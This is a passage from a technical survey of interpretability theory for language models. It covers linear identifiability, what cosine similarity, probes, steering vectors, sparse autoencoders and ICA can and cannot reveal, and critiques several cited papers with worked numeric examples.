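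Liu and colleagues handle this by assuming that the context almost determines all the concepts. They prove that the joint posterior then approaches a product in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and they conclude that its logarithm splits into a sum. This last step doesn't follow. Suppose there are two binary concepts, and the correct combination has probability 0.97 while the other three have 0.01 each. The product of the separate probabilities gives 0.0004 to the combination that is wrong about both concepts, which is 25 times too low. If the correct combination has 0.9997 and the others 0.0001 each, the product is 2,500 times too low. The divergence shrinks because the wrong combinations are rare, but the error in their log-probabilities grows. Independence given the context justifies one direction per concept, but a context can almost determine the concepts without making them independent.

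### Tests on simulated data and language models

In their simulations, Liu and colleagues generated binary concepts, scrambled them into observed binary variables, and trained a small network to predict one observed variable from the rest. A linear classifier on the network's features recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew. The results were similar for four to eight concepts and for sparser and denser dependency graphs. The improvement agrees with the theory, but with enough observed variables, a linear classifier could probably recover the concepts from the raw data, without any training on prediction.

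For real models, nobody can observe the full list of concepts, so Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the formula. They used the same 27 concepts as Jiang and colleagues, each with 4 to 228 word pairs. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the representations of the paired words and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two sides. They then scaled the vectors to unit length and took the inner product of every average difference with every classifier's weight vector. In Pythia, LLaMA-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, the resulting matrix was close to the identity, with large values only where the difference and the classifier belonged to the same concept.

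The pattern in Pythia and LLaMA-2 persisted when the differences and the classifiers came from separate word pairs, so the matches aren't an artefact of reusing data. It disappeared when the labels were shuffled. In Pythia, the pattern also appeared for eight noisier contrasts, such as authentic and fake.

But the test provides little evidence about log posteriors. Any linear classifier that separates two groups has a positive inner product with the difference between their averages, whatever produced the representation. The theory requires an inner product of 1 before scaling, which doesn't imply a cosine near 1. For instance, the weight vector (1, 10) and the difference (1, 0) have an inner product of 1 but a cosine of about 0.1. For concepts that don't match, Liu and colleagues expect values below 1, but any two unit vectors that point in different directions have an inner product below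 1.

Liu and colleagues also tried to check the conditions for dropping the remainder. They converted the outputs of the 27 probes into a distribution over concepts and used it as a stand-in for the posterior. The total variation distances from a reference concept were at most 0.29. Multiplying these distances by |log ε| gave products below 0.09, which they take as evidence that the remainder is negligible. However, their estimate of ε was 0.75, and the theorem requires ε to be close to zero. The products are small mainly because |log 0.75| is only 0.29. If ε were 0.01, the same distances would give products of up to about 1.35.

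### Judging sparse autoencoders against probes

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it is hard to tell whether a feature corresponds to a concept. Researchers often measure how accurately the features reconstruct the activations, but a good reconstruction can still mix several concepts in one feature. Liu and colleagues suggest using supervised probes as the standard for judging features. If the embedding is a linear function of the concepts' log posteriors, a feature for one concept should rise and fall with that concept's log posterior, which a probe trained on word pairs can estimate.

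They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 32,768 features, on the final hidden layer of Pythia models. For each of the 27 concepts, they found the feature whose exponential correlated best with the probe's output. The table gives the average correlation.

| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k (keeps the 32 strongest features) | 0.697 | 0.707 |
| Batch-top-k (sets the limit per batch) | 0.686 | 0.704 |
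| p-annealing (gradually changes the sparsity penalty) | 0.742 | 0.762 |
| Structured (p-annealing plus a low-rank part) | 0.752 | 0.771 |

The paper proposes the structured version, whose low-rank part is meant to capture dependence between concepts. The structured version's lead over p-annealing is about 0.01, no larger than the variation between training runs, so the evidence for an improvement in the average is weak. Both do better than the two top-k methods.

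Comparing unsupervised features with supervised probes is sensible and doesn't depend on the theorem. But the scores need a chance baseline, because the method picks the best of 32,768 features on a small set of words. If the features were independent Gaussian noise, the best match would have a correlation of about 0.4 for a concept with 50 word pairs and about 0.97 for one with 4. The concept with 4 pairs, pronouns and their possessives, scored between 0.87 and 0.995. Real features are sparse and related to one another, so the exact chance level will differ, but high scores on the concepts with the fewest pairs are weak evidence that a feature matches the concept.

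The theorem also covers only the final layer, and Liu and colleagues point out that linear concepts found in middle layers can weaken or change before the output.

### Which hidden variables are the concepts?

The formula applies to any c that contains everything in the context relevant to the next token, so even if it held exactly, it wouldn't show that the hidden variables are human concepts. For example, we could let c be the next token itself. The token then reveals c, so ε = 0, and the log posteriors are the log-probabilities of the next token. The formula reduces to the statement that the embedding is a linear function of M log-ratios, which was already part of the linear identifiability proof. This choice of c has no conceptual content, yet it satisfies the theorem that Liu and colleagues take as evidence that language models capture the factors behind text.

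Dividing c into separate concepts raises a similar problem. Gender and royalty together distinguish "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", but royalty could be replaced by an artificial concept that is true of "king" and "woman" and false of "queen" and "man". Both pairs of concepts describe the same four combinations with the same joint posterior, so the formula gives no reason to prefer royalty.

The gradient-descent argument does treat them differently, because it relies on contexts that determine one concept and leave the rest open. Many English sentences call for a royal word without determining its gender, but hardly any call for "either king or woman". Jiang and colleagues' model therefore suggests that a concept acquires its own direction when text often determines it separately from other concepts. The model assumes that suitable contexts occur, which researchers could test on a corpus.

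### Geometry without named concepts

One can also ask what token prediction encodes without assuming any list of concepts. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, relates the distance between two tokens' unembeddings to how differently the tokens are used. Let H be the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, between the distribution of contexts in which token v₁ appears and the distribution for token v₂. Let D be the squared distance between their unembeddings. Under regularity conditions, Wang proves that

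√(1 − e^(−aD)) − E ≤ H ≤ √(1 − e^(−bD)) + E, with E = √(prediction error / frequency of the rarer token)

where the positive constants a and b depend on the model. If the predictions are accurate, tokens that appear in similar contexts have nearby unembeddings, and tokens that appear in different contexts have distant ones.

The guarantee requires very low prediction error for rare words. For a token that makes up one in 10,000 tokens of the text, keeping E below 0.1 requires an average prediction error below one millionth. The linear ambiguity, which Wang acknowledges, also limits what the distances mean. Equivalent models can have different distances between unembeddings, and a and b must allow for these differences. The further apart a and b are, the less we can infer about usage from the distances.

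In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, a model trained only on next-token prediction learned distances between groups that had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences in their contexts. These distances reflect how tokens are used, which can differ from what they mean. For example, "good" and "bad" occur in many of the same contexts, so their unembeddings can be close even though the words are opposites.

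Wang also derives a guarantee for linear probes. A probe's error beyond the best achievable comes partly from the representation and partly from the limited number of labelled examples. The first part is small only if linear scores on the representation can approximate the evidence for each class. For a given human concept, this depends on how the concept relates to the next token, which accurate prediction alone doesn't determine.

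## What does an unknown linear map leave undetermined about features?

An invertible linear map can change the angles and distances between representation vectors without changing any prediction. Yet researchers often interpret these angles, calling two words similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction and two concepts unrelated if their directions are perpendicular.

The earlier worked example with tokens a, b and c shows that two models can make the same predictions even though the angles between their embeddings differ. In the first model, the contexts with embeddings (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, because their inner product is zero. The second model multiplies every embedding by [[2, 1], [0, 1]], which gives (4, 2) and (3, −1). The cosine between these is 10/(√20 × √10), or about 0.71, so the angle is 45 degrees. For the second context, both models assign probabilities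 of about 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04 to the three tokens, and they agree on the first context too. A researcher using cosine similarity would call the contexts unrelated in the first model and fairly similar in the second.

### What survives and what changes

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* sorts common measurements by the largest class of maps that leaves them unchanged. The table follows its approach, with a few additions.

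| What a researcher measures | Maps that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|
| Whether a flat boundary separates two groups of inputs | Any invertible linear map |
| The predictions of the best unregularised linear probe | Any invertible linear map |
| The dimension of a subspace, and whether it contains another | Any invertible linear map |
| Whether two differences between vectors are parallel | Any invertible linear map |
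| The dot product of an embedding with an unembedding difference | Any invertible linear map, with its inverse transpose on the unembeddings |
| Angles, cosine similarity and nearest neighbours | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
| The subspace of the leading principal components | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
| Lengths, distances and squared reconstruction error | Rotations and reflections |
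| Which quantity a single coordinate encodes | Reordering the coordinates, rescaling them and flipping their signs |

The top half of the table follows from the rules behind the all-or-none theorem, under which a difference v between embeddings becomes Av and probe weights w become A⁻ᵀw. Every linear probe in one model therefore has a counterpart in the other that gives the same output for every input.

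Probes can still differ between equivalent models, because most researchers penalise large weights. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 times smaller in the second model than in the first. A probe then needs a weight 1,000 times as large to read it, and a penalty on squared weights is a million times as large for that weight. The probe might therefore miss a feature that the same method finds easily in the first model.

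Removing the penalty doesn't always make probes trained on equivalent models agree. If the embeddings have M dimensions and there are no more than M + 1 training examples in general position, a flat boundary can separate them perfectly under any labeling. No single probe is then best, and gradient descent on the usual logistic loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin. The margin is a distance, which a linear map can change, so the two models' probes can classify new inputs differently.

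Nearest neighbours can change even under the mild map in the example. In the first model, a context at (0, 0) is closer to (1, 0) than to (0, 1.2). In the second model, these two neighbours are at (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.2), which are 2 and 1.70 from the context, so their order reverses.

### Cosine similarity

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies this problem in recommender systems that give every user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Multiplying one coordinate of all user vectors by any nonzero number and dividing the same coordinate of all item vectors by that number changes no predictions.

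Whether training removes this freedom to rescale depends on the penalty. If the penalty applies only to the predicted scores, as in one common objective, all these rescaled solutions are equally good. Steck and colleagues show that when the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of scales makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, while another choice gives quite different similarities with the same predictions.

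If the penalty instead applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, the solution is unique up to a rotation, so the cosines are well defined, though not necessarily good measures of similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, the cosines varied widely between three scalings of the first solution, and the second objective gave another pattern.

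Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep models. Their uniqueness result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because weight decay in those models penalises the weights of the network that computes f(x), not the embeddings.

Word embeddings have the same ambiguity. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that the training objectives of Word2Vec and the similar GloVe method depend on the word and context vectors only through their products. Researchers then evaluate the word vectors by cosine similarity. An invertible d × d matrix has d² degrees of freedom. Rotations and uniform rescaling, which preserve cosines, account for d(d − 1)/2 + 1 of them. The remaining d(d + 1)/2 − 1, or 45,149 for 300-dimensional vectors, can change the cosines.

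Carrington and colleagues measured how much this matters using two sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They rescaled each of the 300 coordinates to make the cosines match the ratings as closely as possible. This rescaling does not affect the training objective. They also tried whitening the word vectors so that all directions have equal weight. The table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings.

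| Word vectors and test | As trained | Whitened | Best rescaling found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, WordSim-353 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| Word2Vec, WordSim-353 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| GloVe, SimLex-999 | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| Word2Vec, SimLex-999 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |

The last column overstates what rescaling could achieve on new words, because Carrington and colleagues fitted 300 numbers to as few as 353 word pairs and scored them on the same pairs. They say that practical use would need cross-validation. The table still shows that two methods can differ on such a benchmark only because their training runs ended at different, equally good solutions.

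Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that cosine similarity is meaningful when training itself forces the vectors to have unit length, as many contrastive methods do. Rescaling the coordinates usually breaks this constraint, but Bouhsine's proof wrongly claims that it always does. For example, the item vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which still have unit length but are 60 degrees apart. If the user vectors are unconstrained, rescaling them inversely keeps every dot product the same.

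The claim does hold when enough varied vectors have unit length. If A preserves all their lengths, then fᵀ(AᵀA − I)f = 0 for each vector f. The symmetric matrix AᵀA − I has M(M + 1)/2 independent entries, so M(M + 1)/2 vectors in general position force it to be zero, which makes A a rotation or reflection. For a width of M = 768, this takes 295,296 vectors. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens isn't enough, but there are far more than 295,296 possible contexts.

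This matters for language models such as LLaMA-2, which rescale the final vector to a fixed length and then multiply each coordinate by a learned number. Suppose two such models make identical predictions, have the same width and satisfy the diversity condition. If their contexts are varied enough, the vectors before the learned multiplication differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the cosine between any two contexts' vectors is the same in both models. After the multiplication, the cosines can differ, because doubling a learned multiplier and halving the matching coordinate of every unembedding leaves the predictions unchanged. Two researchers can therefore report different similarities for the same model if one measures the vectors before the multiplication and the other measures them after it.

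### Steering vectors

In the first model of the example, adding v = (1, 0) to an embedding raises the log-odds of b against a by 1 and doesn't affect the log-odds of c against a. In the second model, the vector with this effect is Av = (2, 0), which is twice as long. The vector that raises the log-odds of c against a by 1 without affecting those of b against a is (0, 1) in the first model and (1, 1) in the second, which is 1.41 times as long. No single factor converts lengths in one model into lengths in the other, so a longer steering vector isn't necessarily a stronger intervention. The change in log-odds, v·d, is a fairer comparison because it is the same in both models.

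Steering methods handle vector length differently, even within one model. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Contrastive Activation Addition rescales its vectors so that different behaviours have comparable lengths, while Activation Addition does not rescale its vectors. The same steering coefficient therefore produces a different displacement in each method.

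Some researchers also use a probe's weights as a steering vector. In the first model, the probe for b against a has weights (1, 0), and adding them to an embedding raises the log-odds of b against a and leaves those of c against a unchanged. In the second model, the same probe has weights (0.5, −0.5), and adding them raises the log-odds of b against a by 0.5 but lowers those of c against a by 0.5. The two probes therefore have different side effects as steering vectors even though they give identical readings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proves that in two or more dimensions, no rule can convert probe weights into steering vectors consistently for every A unless one chooses an inner product.

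Directional ablation has a similar problem. It removes a concept by subtracting the part of an embedding that lies along the concept's direction. For example, Arditi and colleagues used one vector both to add refusal to a chat model and to remove it. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the embedding (1, 2) in the first model gives (0, 2), so the score of b becomes 0. The corresponding direction in the second model also lies along the first axis, and removing it from (4, 2) again gives (0, 2). But there the score of b becomes −1. A version that uses both the steering vector v and the probe weights w avoids the discrepancy:

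f − (w·f / w·v) v

In the second model this gives (2, 2), whose scores for b and c are 0 and 2, as in the first.

### Circular features

A feature can require more than one direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* cites work by Engels and colleagues on the days of the week and the months, which language models represent as points on a circle in a plane. A single direction isn't enough because the last day or month has to be next to the first.

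If p and q are perpendicular vectors of equal length, the circle consists of the points p cos θ + q sin θ. The map A sends these to Ap cos θ + Aq sin θ, which form an ellipse in a plane. The days stay in the same order around the ring, but the distances between them change. When the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, consecutive days are 0.87 apart. If Monday is at (1, 0), the matrix from the example puts Tuesday 0.78 from Monday but Thursday 1.97 from Wednesday. So uneven spacing in a plot isn't good evidence that a model treats some days as more alike than others.

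The cyclic structure doesn't depend on A. In the first model, a rotation R by a seventh of a turn moves each day to the next. In the second model, ARA⁻¹ does this. Applying it seven times still returns every day to its starting point, although it generally isn't a rotation. All equivalent models therefore have a linear "next day" operation of period seven, but the days form a circle in only some of them.

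The plane can also be harder to find in one model than in another, because stretching other directions can push it out of the first principal components.

### Sparse codes

Suppose a sparse autoencoder writes an activation as f = Dz, where the columns of D are its dictionary vectors and most entries of the code z are zero. Then

Af = (AD)z

The code is the same in the second model, and only the dictionary changes. Multiplying a trained autoencoder's dictionary by A and its encoder weights by A⁻¹ converts it for use on the second model and keeps every feature active on the same inputs.

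Training a new autoencoder on the second model may still produce different features, because the usual loss measures squared distance. If the reconstruction of f has error r, the converted reconstruction of Af has error Ar, whose size depends on which directions A stretches. Suppose the dictionary vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one may be active at a time. For the activation (3, 2), using the first vector leaves a squared error of 4 and using the second leaves 9, so the first is better. An equivalent model doubles the second coordinate, giving (3, 4), so the errors become 16 and 9 and the second is better. The autoencoder would then use a different feature for the same input, even though the two models make the same predictions.

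The sparsity penalty can also change. Many sparse autoencoders fix their dictionary vectors at length one. If A doubles the length of a dictionary vector, rescaling it to length one doubles the corresponding entry of the code, and with it that entry's contribution to a penalty on the sum of the entries. The larger penalty pushes training toward using that feature less. Whether sparsity can determine the true dictionary at all is a separate question.

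### An inner product that equivalent models share

Park and colleagues recognised that training doesn't determine an inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles. They proposed choosing one based on what concepts mean. If two concepts can vary independently, as gender and language can, their directions should be perpendicular. They call an inner product with this property causal.

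One could look for it by collecting many concept directions and finding an inner product that makes the right pairs perpendicular, but this would require a huge number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead make an assumption about words. If we draw a token uniformly from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, this tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They take this to mean that the steering directions for such concepts give uncorrelated scores across the vocabulary. The assumption leaves one free scale per concept, and they set all these scales to 1. The inner product of two unembedding differences d₁ and d₂ is then

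⟨d₁, d₂⟩ = d₁ᵀ C⁻¹ d₂

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary.

This quantity doesn't depend on A. In an equivalent model, the differences become A⁻ᵀd₁ and A⁻ᵀd₂, and the covariance becomes A⁻ᵀCA⁻¹, whose inverse is AC⁻¹Aᵀ. Hence

(A⁻ᵀd₁)ᵀ (AC⁻¹Aᵀ) (A⁻ᵀd₂) = d₁ᵀ C⁻¹ d₂

The causal inner product also converts probe weights into steering vectors. The weights w become C⁻¹w in the first model and AC⁻¹w in the second, and these two vectors have the same effect on the predictions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the causal inner product in a related way, to put embeddings and unembeddings in a single space.

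For embeddings, the matching inner product f(x₁)ᵀC f(x₂) is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the token scores for the two contexts. The corresponding cosine is the correlation between those scores. In the example, the scores for a, b and c are 0, 1, 2 in the first context and 0, 2, −1 in the second. Their correlation is −0.33, which corresponds to an angle of 109 degrees in both models.

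But a correlation over tokens depends on how the tokens are weighted. If a, b and c have weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 instead of a third each, the correlation becomes 0.18 and the angle 80 degrees. The result is again the same in both models, so invariance under A can't determine the weights.

Park and colleagues weight all tokens equally because weighting them by frequency in text would bring in accidental correlations between concepts. As a result, a rare fragment of a word counts as much as "the". Picozzi uses the Fisher metric, which weights each token by the probability the model gives it in the current context, so the inner product is different in every context. This metric estimates how much a small change to an activation will alter the model's predictions. In 99 tests on 11 models, the ratio of the measured change to the estimated one had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to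 1.224. The Fisher metric is the better choice for predicting the effects of small interventions, but these results don't show that its right angles separate unrelated concepts.

It is also unclear whether angles under the causal inner product reflect meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha et al., 2025) reports that the perpendicular directions found with Park and colleagues' method appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. An extreme case shows how this can happen. Multiplying by C⁻¹ has the same effect as whitening the unembeddings. If a diverse model of width M has only M + 1 tokens, whitening always places them at equal distances from one another, whatever the tokens mean and whatever the model predicts. In the three-token example, they form an equilateral triangle. A real vocabulary is much larger than the width, so some structure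 remains, but a right angle after whitening still has to be compared with the angles between arbitrary word pairs. Whitening also had mixed results in Carrington and colleagues' tests, which suggests that it isn't a reliable way to recover human judgements of similarity.

### Do the lost quantities matter?

One can argue that if two models make the same predictions and allow the same linear readouts, a difference in their angles is only a difference in notation. Nielsen and colleagues take this position on measures of similarity between models, which they think should ignore any change that doesn't affect the predictions. Researchers can also restate most of the practices above so that they don't depend on A. For example, they can measure a steering vector by its effect on log-odds, and a sparse autoencoder by how much its reconstructions change the predictions.

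This defence is convincing for questions about what a model outputs, but less so for a method that itself uses angles. KeyDiff, for example, saves memory in language models by discarding some of the key vectors used in attention, which it chooses by cosine similarity. Attention depends on the dot products of queries and keys, so one can transform all the queries in an attention head by a matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the model's outputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that KeyDiff could then discard different tokens. Position encodings in many current models restrict these transformations, but they still allow separate rescalings that change the cosines. The paper suggests comparing two keys by how much swapping them would change the attention scores on average, which gives the same answer under any of these transformations.

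A researcher might also reply that training produced one particular network, and its angles are facts about that network. The paper accepts this but says that anyone who generalises from these angles must show that they are stable across training runs. The nearly rigid relation between Nelson and colleagues' two Pythia models is some evidence of this, but two runs of the same training recipe can't show that a different recipe would give the same angles.

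The defence is weakest when the goal is to identify individual features. If a researcher already has a concept in mind, such as whether the text is French, a linear readout is enough, and it will give the same result in equivalent models. But interpretability research also tries to discover which features a model uses without starting from a list of concepts. Linear readouts can't identify those features, because every direction defines a readout. In the example, the first model has coordinates u and v, and the second has 2u + v and v. All three quantities are linear readouts in both models, and there is no basis in the predictions for calling u a feature and 2u + v a mixture.

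A convention can always make the coordinates unique. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) does this for a Word2Vec-style model with K-dimensional vectors by fixing K of them in advance. In a softmax predictor, one could likewise fix M independent unembedding differences as the coordinate axes, so that each coordinate of an embedding is the log-ratio of a chosen token's probability to the pivot's. Every model with the same predictions would then have identical embeddings. But choosing different tokens would give different coordinates, so the convention makes models easy to compare without showing which features they use.

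## Can further assumptions remove the linear ambiguity?

Two models that make the same predictions can still have embeddings that differ by an unknown invertible matrix A. An assumption about the embeddings can rule out most of the possible matrices. If all embeddings have the same length, A can only rotate or reflect them. If they consist of independent or sparse parts, individual directions may also be recoverable. But the assumption has to be true of the model. Even then, directions that every training run shares may not match any real factor behind the text.

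### Embeddings of fixed length

If a varied enough set of embeddings has the same fixed length in both models, A must be a rotation or reflection, as explained in the discussion of cosine similarity. The set is varied enough if the outer products ffᵀ of its embeddings span the space of symmetric matrices.

In LLaMA-2 and similar models, this applies to the vector n(x) before the learned multipliers γ, known as the gain. We can count the gain as part of the output layer. If ⊙ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, then

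(γ ⊙ n(x))·g(y) = n(x)·(γ ⊙ g(y))

The model is therefore a softmax predictor with embeddings n(x) and unembeddings γ ⊙ g(y). The theorem gives n′ = Qn for a rotation or reflection Q. Since Q is its own inverse transpose, differences between the rescaled unembeddings also change only by Q. Equivalent models therefore have the same distances between tokens and the same angles between contexts, provided that both are measured with γ applied to the unembeddings rather than the embeddings.

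GPT-2 and Pythia use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned offset at the end. The normalised vectors lie on a sphere with one dimension fewer. The offset acts as an output bias, so the map between two equivalent models could include a shift as well as a linear part. With sufficiently varied contexts, however, the map is again a rotation or reflection, because stretching or shifting the sphere would change it.

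The architecture guarantees the fixed length (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), and anyone with access to the weights can check the variety of the contexts by computing the rank of a matrix. This is feasible for a width of 768, where the matrix has about 87 billion entries, but a full check is infeasible for a width of 4,096, where it has about 70 trillion. Full rank is also only a minimum requirement. If the outer products barely cover some direction, two models with slightly different predictions could still differ by a large stretch.

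Once only a rotation remains, principal component analysis gives coordinates that all equivalent models share. If one model has a principal axis v and a representation n, a model rotated by Q has Qv and Qn, and the coordinate is the same because (Qv)·(Qn) = v·n. If no two components have the same variance, only the signs of the coordinates are arbitrary. However, the axes depend on the sample of texts, so coordinates that are reproducible on one dataset may not be stable features of the model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compared principal components across five datasets, using models that turn a whole text into one vector. Most pairs of datasets had no components in common, and no pair shared more than 15 per cent.

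### Independent components

Whitening also reduces A to a rotation or reflection, as it did for JEPAs, and it works even if the embeddings vary in length. Researchers can whiten the embeddings of any trained model by subtracting their mean and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix.

ICA then finds the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible. Suppose two independent factors each take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. Along the factors' own axes, the average fourth power of a coordinate is 1. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each coordinate is 0 half the time and ±√2 otherwise, and the average rises to 2. A Gaussian variable with variance 1 has an average of 3, so the factors' own axes are the least Gaussian. Rotating the data doesn't change this, so ICA finds the same factors in both models, up to order and sign.

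For two models to agree in this way, the ICA objective needs only a single best rotation, apart from reordering and sign flips. The components don't have to be truly independent. Nelson and colleagues use this to prove that ICA tolerates small disagreements. If two models' embeddings agree up to a linear map with an error of at most ε, their ICA coordinates agree up to a signed permutation with an error of at most

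ε′ = Kε + K′ε²

K and K′ depend on the spread of the embeddings, the number of dimensions and how sharply the ICA objective peaks at its optimum.

These constants are large even in the easiest case, where A is a rotation and the embeddings vary equally in all 768 directions. Whitening then changes only the scale, yet the proof allows it to multiply the relative error by 769. The theorem therefore shows that ICA preserves agreement as ε goes to zero, but it gives little information about models with a measurable error.

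Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to the pairs of pretrained models they had fitted rigid and linear maps between. Fitting a rigid map uses matching vectors from both models, whereas ICA is run on each model separately and the coordinates are paired up only afterwards. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the largest distance between two vectors.

| Pair of models | Raw coordinates, best order and signs | ICA coordinates | Best rigid map | Share of the gap closed by ICA (per cent) |
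|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 25 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 59 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 38 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 40 |

The conclusion that ICA removes a substantial part of the ambiguity is fair for the masked autoencoders but too strong for Pythia, where the error falls by only 8 per cent. The reduction may be small because ICA can't determine the rotation among directions along which the data are close to Gaussian, and a 768-dimensional embedding may contain many of these.

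### Do independent components match real factors?

Reproducible axes match the factors behind the data only under stronger assumptions. In Nelson and colleagues' recovery theorem for autoencoders, the learned representation matches the true factors only up to a rigid map. They prove that if the factors are also independent and non-Gaussian, ICA approximately recovers each one, up to order and sign.

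They tested this on four image datasets with known factors, such as an object's colour and position. They trained ordinary autoencoders, varied only the weight decay, and applied ICA to the compressed representation. Their main measure was modularity, the degree to which each coordinate encodes a single factor. On average, ICA raised modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best of three specialised methods reached 0.59. On compactness, which is high when each factor occupies only one coordinate, ICA scored 0.40 and the best specialised method scored 0.59.

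The benefit was smallest on MPI3D, the only one of the four datasets with real photographs, where modularity rose from 0.42 to 0.44. The best specialised method reached 0.51. Nelson and colleagues also used the true factors to choose when to stop training, as the benchmark's protocol allows. Nobody could do this with a language model, because its true factors are unknown.

Their test on cell microscopy is closer to a realistic use. A large masked autoencoder had learned to represent images of stained cells, and the task was to detect whether a particular gene had been edited. Images from different plates (the trays that hold the cells) also differ for technical reasons, so the researchers trained an ensemble of decision trees on some plates and tested it on others. Each tree splits the data on one coordinate at a time, so the choice of axes affects the ensemble's accuracy.

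For the gene MTOR, the probability that the classifier ranked an edited sample above an unedited one was 0.663 with the original embeddings, 0.690 after whitening, and 0.705 after whitening and ICA. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.679. Across six genes, ICA scored 0.023 to 0.043 higher than a random rotation. This is good evidence that the ICA axes are more useful than arbitrary ones, although it doesn't show that any single axis corresponds to a biological process.

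Independence is harder to defend for text. ICA coordinates are uncorrelated by construction, so two correlated concepts can't both be coordinates. If formal texts in a corpus are more often in French, for example, formality and French can't both have their own components. Changing the corpus would change the correlation and therefore the components. ICA also returns at most as many components as the embedding has dimensions, while a language model may represent many more concepts than that.

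Researchers can test the independence assumption on an open model by running ICA on one sample of text and then checking whether the sizes of the components are correlated on another sample. A strong correlation would refute the assumption, while a weak one would support it but wouldn't show that the components are the concepts behind the text.

### Sparse weights across tasks

Sparsity can single out axes without requiring the factors to be independent. Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) studied a version for multi-task learning, which assumes that each of many prediction tasks depends on only a few factors. Suppose the factors are u and v, and the two tasks are to predict u and to predict v. The tasks' weights on u and v are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with two nonzero entries. If a model's coordinates are instead 2u + v and v, as in the earlier example, the weights become (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1),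 with three nonzero entries. Choosing the coordinates with the fewest nonzero weights recovers u and v, up to order and scale.

The result depends on the tasks. If the tasks were to predict u + v and u − v, the sparsest coordinates would be u + v and u − v rather than u and v. The method therefore needs tasks that use the factors in sufficiently varied combinations.

In a language model, comparisons between tokens can serve as the tasks, because the difference between two tokens' unembeddings is the weight vector that predicts the log-ratio of their probabilities. One could search for coordinates in which these differences have few nonzero entries, then check whether the sparsity persists for tokens left out of the search. But like ICA, this search can find at most as many coordinates as the representation has dimensions.

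### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Sparse coding assumes that each embedding is a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, with one vector per feature, and it allows more features than dimensions. This assumption can identify the features' directions. For example, suppose that embeddings have two dimensions and the dictionary has three vectors, only one of which is active at a time. The embeddings then lie on three lines through the origin. An invertible matrix maps lines to lines, so the embeddings of every equivalent model also lie on three lines, which give the directions of that model's dictionary vectors. If two features are active at a time in a larger space, the embeddings lie in planes, and the planes that contain a given feature's vector meet in a line that gives its direction.

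*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on a classical theorem of this kind. The theorem's main requirement is the spark condition, under which two different codes with at most k nonzero entries never produce the same vector. Equivalently, any 2k dictionary vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least 2k dimensions. An invertible matrix preserves linear independence, so if the condition holds in one model, it holds for the corresponding dictionary in every equivalent model of the same width.

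Suppose that two dictionaries of d vectors both satisfy the condition and both reproduce the same data exactly, with at most k active features per example. If the data are varied enough, the dictionaries are identical up to the order and scale of their vectors. The theorem guarantees enough variety with a suitable set of

k × (the number of ways to choose k features from d)²

examples. For d = 16 and k = 3, this is 940,800. For 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, a common size for experiments, it is more than 10³⁶⁰. Fewer examples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

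Song and colleagues argue that training pushes TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features for each input, towards the theorem's conditions. Their codes are exactly k-sparse, training reduces the reconstruction error, and an encoder that recovers every k-sparse code from the vector it produces implies the spark condition. But reconstruction can be far from exact in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with k = 64 and 16,384 features, and these explained 89 per cent of the variance. Even perfect reconstruction would show only that the encoder recovers the codes it assigns to the data, not all possible k-sparse codes.

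On artificial data, the approach works well if the autoencoder has the right size. Song and colleagues generated eight-dimensional vectors from 16 true features, with three active at a time. The average cosine similarity between learned features and the true features they were matched to was 0.97 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.63 for a standard one, which uses a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active features.

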